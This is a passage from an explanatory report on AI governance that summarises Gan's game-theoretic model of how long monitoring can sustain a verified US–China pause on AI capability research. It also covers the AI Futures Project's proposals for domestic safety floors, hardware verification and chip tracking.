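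### How long verification can hold an agreement together

Two countries can check each other only if each has time to act on what it finds. In his paper on verified restraint, Gan models a leading country and a follower six months behind that both pause capability research. The follower would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped, because it initially gets 81% of its progress by learning from the leader and has less left to learn as the gap closes.

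A simplified version of the model shows why. Suppose that when the leader stops, copying contributes *u* times as much to the follower's progress as the follower's own research does. The follower then needs (1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) ÷ *u* times its original lag to catch up. If *u* is 3.9, a follower that starts six months behind needs 12 months to catch up, while one that copied nothing would need six.

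Each government values the possible outcomes as follows. Gan chose these values for illustration and did not estimate them from evidence.

| Outcome for one country | Value |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and gets away with it | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It pauses while the other gets away with advancing | 0.6 |

If inspectors catch a secret programme in time, the other country restarts its own and both get 1. A country that cheats therefore expects 3.2 − 2.2*q*, where *q* is the chance of timely detection. This expected value falls to 2.5, the value of complying, when *q* is about 32%. At that level of monitoring, a country that cheated would have a 68% chance of not being caught in time.

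As the follower gains compute, it needs less time to catch up, so inspectors must work faster to keep the same chance of finding a secret programme in time. In the model, the necessary monitoring costs each country more every month, while the gain from cooperating stays at 1.5.

| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
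| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | No |

Cooperation stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months, when the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this period to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If a country needs two months to restart its research after a finding, the agreement lasts only 10.9 months.

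A spending floor could make the agreement last longer. Gan considers a treaty that requires the follower to match the leader's safety research during the pause. This makes cooperation safer without making a secret advance more attractive, so both countries will pay more to protect the agreement. In his example, the agreement lasts 25.5 months instead of 18.9. Inspectors would have to verify the research as well as the pause, but the agreement would still last longer as long as the cost of monitoring rose by less than 27%.

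Similar countries have less time to respond. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months if it learned nothing from the leader. The two could not begin an agreement at the original monitoring cost, but they could at half that cost.

These dates depend heavily on the assumptions. Gan's main example uses milder risks than his takeoff scenario, in which full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. With those higher risks, racing is so dangerous at first that the leader would rather wait than respond to a secret advance. Its threat to restart therefore isn't credible at first, and cooperation works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, cooperation brings so little benefit that it ends almost at once.

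The model also treats being temporarily overtaken as a decisive loss. In one of Gan's simulations, the follower overtakes the leader during the pause, but the leader still finishes first after restarting. However, the monitoring cost leaves out the danger of letting a rival inspect secret facilities, which would make cooperation harder. Gan notes that this danger may be one reason arms control is rare. False alarms would make cooperation harder still, while the prospect of renewing the agreement could make it easier.

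### What changes when domestic pacing becomes international

The AI Futures Project would use broadly the same minimums and risk limits in an international agreement as within the United States. The biggest difference is how much time would be available. The project estimates that the United States could slow down alone for about a year before losing its lead, whereas an agreement with China could provide years or possibly decades. Governments would then have time to develop and improve methods that are hard to introduce quickly, such as risk ceilings.

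A long agreement creates its own danger because chips that neither country uses for capability research accumulate. If compute doubled every six months throughout a five-year pause, each country would end with about 1,000 times as much as it started with. Chip production may not keep up that pace, but even a much smaller stockpile could lead to a very fast race if the agreement collapsed. The group therefore included "mutually assured compute destruction" in its international plan to keep the stockpile from being used in such a race, a measure that a domestic floor doesn't need.

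Verification also has to withstand cheating by governments rather than companies. The AI Futures Project thinks that auditors inside companies, backed by the law, should be enough within the United States. Software proofs could strengthen their checks, since a company is unlikely to tamper physically with its own data centres. A government might do so, or interfere with chips before they arrive. The group therefore wants stronger hardware checks, such as devices that monitor traffic between machines and modifications that restrict chips to running finished models. Neither works on "dark compute", chips that inspectors don't know about, so governments would need to start tracking chips before the agreement begins.

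Without such preparation, each country might have to temporarily shut down most of its AI chips to convince the other that it had stopped. The two would also have to agree on auditors, whereas a single government can appoint them.

Secrecy matters less in some ways once both countries have stopped racing. The AI Futures Project's international plan would make all AI research public, which would make hidden work easier to notice and reduce the reward for capability research. If the United States alone published all its research, it would give its discoveries to a country that was still racing. For a domestic floor, the group therefore asks only for the publication of safety research.

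### Whether an American floor would help or hinder one with China

The AI Futures Project gives several reasons for the United States to start with domestic rules. China might adopt similar rules because it also wants AI to be safe. Even if it didn't, American regulators would learn how to run such a system before they had to negotiate one. Slower American progress would also leave Chinese developers with less to copy or steal, and a pause in the race could give American companies time to improve their security. If China came close to overtaking the United States, the United States could speed up again.

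The main argument against the United States adopting a floor first is that doing so alone could use up the lead that makes an agreement possible. China would also get some of the benefit of American restraint without giving anything up, which would weaken its reason to offer anything in return. Gan doesn't model the negotiations, but he estimates the effects of different American rules if the follower kept racing. The table treats the leading country as a single developer. The first column of probabilities assumes that the danger from both countries ends when either completes the takeoff period. The second assumes that each country remains dangerous until it completes the period itself.

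| Rule in the leading country | Shortest catch-up time | Global chance of catastrophe, danger ends with the first | Global chance, danger continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9 months | 80% | 99% |
| 25% safety share, taken from customers | 9.9 months | 57% | 99% |
| 5% research, 25% safety, 70% customers | 4.5 months | 41% | 86% |
| Monthly ceiling on risk | 1.5 months | 97% | 99% |

A safety share taken from customers does not shorten the leader's lead, because capability research continues at full speed. It could still slow deployment that a government wants for economic or military reasons. Rival firms might also respond by racing harder, a response that this version of the model leaves out. The stricter rule, with both domestic minimums, lowers the risk further but cuts the shortest catch-up time to 4.5 months. That is below the 6.89 months that cooperation requires in Gan's main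 example, so an American government that waited too long to negotiate might no longer have enough time to answer a secret advance.

The risk ceiling has the worst result because it slows the leader late in the takeoff period, when models are most dangerous, and lets an unrestrained follower catch up. The AI Futures Project favours a ceiling partly because it slows progress late, but a ceiling that works well when it binds everyone can do harm when it binds only one country.

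Which argument is stronger therefore depends on the floor. A modest safety share would give American regulators practice without giving up much of the lead, so it seems more likely to help a later agreement than to hinder it. A strict limit on capability research is harder to justify before China has accepted a similar one. The AI Futures Project suggests adjusting the American risk limit to what China does, and Congress could write a spending floor the same way. The law could start with a low safety share, specify higher minimums that would apply once inspectors confirmed China had matched them, and suspend those minimums if China stopped complying.
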